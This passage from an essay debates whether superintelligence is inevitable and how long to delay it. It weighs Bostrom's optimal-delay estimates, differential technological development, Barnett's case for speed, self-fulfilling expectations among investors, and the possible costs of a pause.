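where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The table shows the results for several starting risks and rates of progress on safety.

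| Risk of extinction if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Delaying superintelligence is pointless if waiting barely reduces the risk, and a short delay is enough if the risk falls quickly. The longest delays make sense when the risk is high and falls fairly slowly. In most of these cases, the best date shifts by only months or years.

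The answer changes if future generations count. Two decades ago Bostrom concluded that a delay of "over 10 million years" might be justified if it lowered existential risk by one percentage point, according to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. That calculation included everyone who might ever live, so it doesn't contradict his new one, but a reader who cares about both present and future people gets no clear advice from either. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the new paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's own advice is more cautious than one would expect from his 97 per cent figure. He would move quickly until the machine is nearly ready and then be prepared to slow down, because safety researchers can learn most from a system they can test.

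### The order and manner of its arrival

Even if superintelligence is inevitable, people can still choose what to build before it arrives. Drago recommends differential technological development, speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangers. For example, engineers can improve defences against computer attacks without first inventing better attacks. He also cites renewable energy, which governments subsidised while fossil fuels were still cheaper. Solar power then became competitive as manufacturers gained experience. He wants investors to give the same early support to AI that makes workers more productive, such as systems that learn one person's knowledge and act only for that person. His own company is building these systems, so he has a financial interest in the recommendation.

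The energy example shows that people can choose which of several substitutes to develop first, but not that the one they choose will win. Drago admits that tools for workers might lose their market if automation took away their customers' wages first. But his argument doesn't depend on the tools succeeding permanently. If they stayed competitive for 20 years, people would have that long to change tax laws, acquire shares in AI companies or strengthen their unions.

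Those years could matter a great deal, even in the view of Matthew Barnett, one of the writers at Mechanize. Drago quotes his guess that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, public support or charity. Whether they can depends on who owns what and which laws are in force when their wages disappear, and neither follows from the fact that automation is coming.

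Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, replies that anyone who wants a delay for the sake of the far future must show that it would have lasting effects, and that nobody can predict these. He adds that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, not because engineers paused to think. This is a good argument about accidents that leave somebody to investigate them, but an uncontrolled superintelligence might leave nobody. The case for delay can also rest on the billions of people alive now, to whom Barnett gives most weight, because a badly managed transition could kill them.

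The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected to Mechanize's essay on other grounds. He argued that its history describes a humanity that could hardly act together, but that this capacity can grow, and a civilisation with enough of it could choose its own path. There is some evidence that the capacity can grow. Before the nineteenth century there were almost no permanent international organisations, whereas every member of the United Nations has now joined the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. By Mechanize's own reasoning, better methods of cooperation should be waiting to be discovered, like any other technology. But they would have to come in time, and Kulveit expects something like a race between people who build tools for cooperation and people whose work leaves humanity with less power to decide anything.

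### How belief in inevitability can make itself true

Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discovery, also introduced the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". His 1948 example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear a false rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money.

O'Sullivan thinks something similar is happening with AI. Investors put in money because they expect human-level AI soon, researchers join the companies where they think the future lies, and governments put off regulation to avoid holding back their own industry. Other kinds of AI research then lose money and staff, which makes the prediction look more plausible. Talk of an arms race with China also makes cooperation seem naive or unpatriotic. This last effect may be the most important, because in the race game described earlier, a state convinced that its rival will never stop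 has little reason to stop either.

Fisher and Severini similarly write that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

Investors' expectations can greatly change a project's chance of success. Suppose a project has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding within 20 years if investors fund it, and a 20 per cent chance if they don't. They will fund it only if they think success is more likely than not. The chance is therefore 80 per cent if they expect success and 20 per cent if they expect failure. Either expectation is reasonable if everyone shares it, so neither outcome was inevitable beforehand.

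But suppose the investors never pay, and every later 20-year period offers the same 20 per cent chance. The project then has an 89 per cent chance of success within two centuries, so pessimism would mostly delay it. Belief could decide whether superintelligence ever arrives only if it supported something lasting, such as a prohibition that each generation renews. Optimism doesn't guarantee success either. Investors in the 1980s had great faith in expert systems, but their money didn't make those programs intelligent.

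### Whose view of history, and whose interest

Fisher and Severini trace much of the disagreement about AI to different views of past technology. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". They argue that everyone in the debate has to take a position on whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technology will keep growing exponentially. They think these positions depend more on a person's philosophy of history than on technical knowledge.

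Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about how to interpret much of the same data. Kurzweil sees exponential growth, while Modis sees the lower half of an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. The data so far fit both. Modis's method has also failed. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72 per cent of the population, but in the United States it has reached about 92 per cent.

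Fisher and Severini conclude that historians and philosophers should have more say in the debate, and that anyone who claims certainty carries a heavy burden of proof. They are right about the burden of proof, but they go too far in suggesting that scientific evidence can't answer these questions. Since they wrote in January 2025, AI has done work in mathematics and AI research that should change the mind of anyone who doubted machines could do it.

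In December 2025, O'Sullivan questioned the motives of AI company leaders, who he thinks present their own decisions as a force of nature. When they say nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us." In his account, the story raises the value of companies that have yet to show steady profits, makes their leaders seem indispensable and leaves the public with little to decide. He adds that the companies and their investors keep the gains if the promised machines arrive, while the public pays much of the bill for data centres and industrial policy if they don't.

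O'Sullivan may be right about all of this, and superintelligence could still be inevitable. If an executive would call it inevitable whether or not it was, we learn nothing from the statement and have to look at the evidence ourselves. O'Sullivan also offers some evidence that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. That was a fair complaint about the early forecasts, but recent ones have more often underestimated how fast AI would progress.

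His proposals don't depend on the forecast, as he says. Citizens' assemblies could decide whether a city uses facial recognition, and governments could make developers prove that a system is safe before releasing it. Both would be worth considering even if superintelligence were certain.

### A halt could be possible and still be a mistake

People who reject inevitability sometimes make the opposite error. They show that governments could stop superintelligence, then write as if it followed that governments should stop it, or that doing so would have few downsides.

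Matthew Barnett estimates that delaying superintelligence by ten years would mean nearly a billion deaths from disease and ageing that AI might have prevented. That looks high, since Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives about 620 million from all causes over ten years, but the correction hardly weakens Barnett's point. He would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay for one point. If superintelligence ended all deaths as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost, which supports both of his judgements. If superintelligence prevented only half of those deaths, 0.4 points would be enough. Barnett's case for speed therefore depends on his belief that the risk is very low and that waiting would barely reduce it.

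Bostrom lists further ways a pause could go wrong. If governments paused too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories, where the public would know less about it. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress afterwards sudden and more dangerous. The officials who enforced the pause might acquire the powers of a police state. He also worries that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, which would deprive humanity of every benefit superintelligence might have brought. Anyone who believes superintelligence is inevitable can't share this last worry, because on their view a ban could only delay superintelligence, and the people it harmed would be those who died before it ended.

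How much people would lose by delaying superintelligence also depends on what they could achieve without it. Drago hopes that narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, could provide much of the medical benefit with far less danger. Barnett doubts this. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners also needed other industries, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He expects general-purpose AI agents to do far more for health because they could speed up all the other industries that medicine depends on, though he accepts that the same usefulness makes them dangerous. A government could forbid superintelligence and still get many of the cures if Drago is right, but if Barnett is right, a halt would give up most of the benefit along with the risk.
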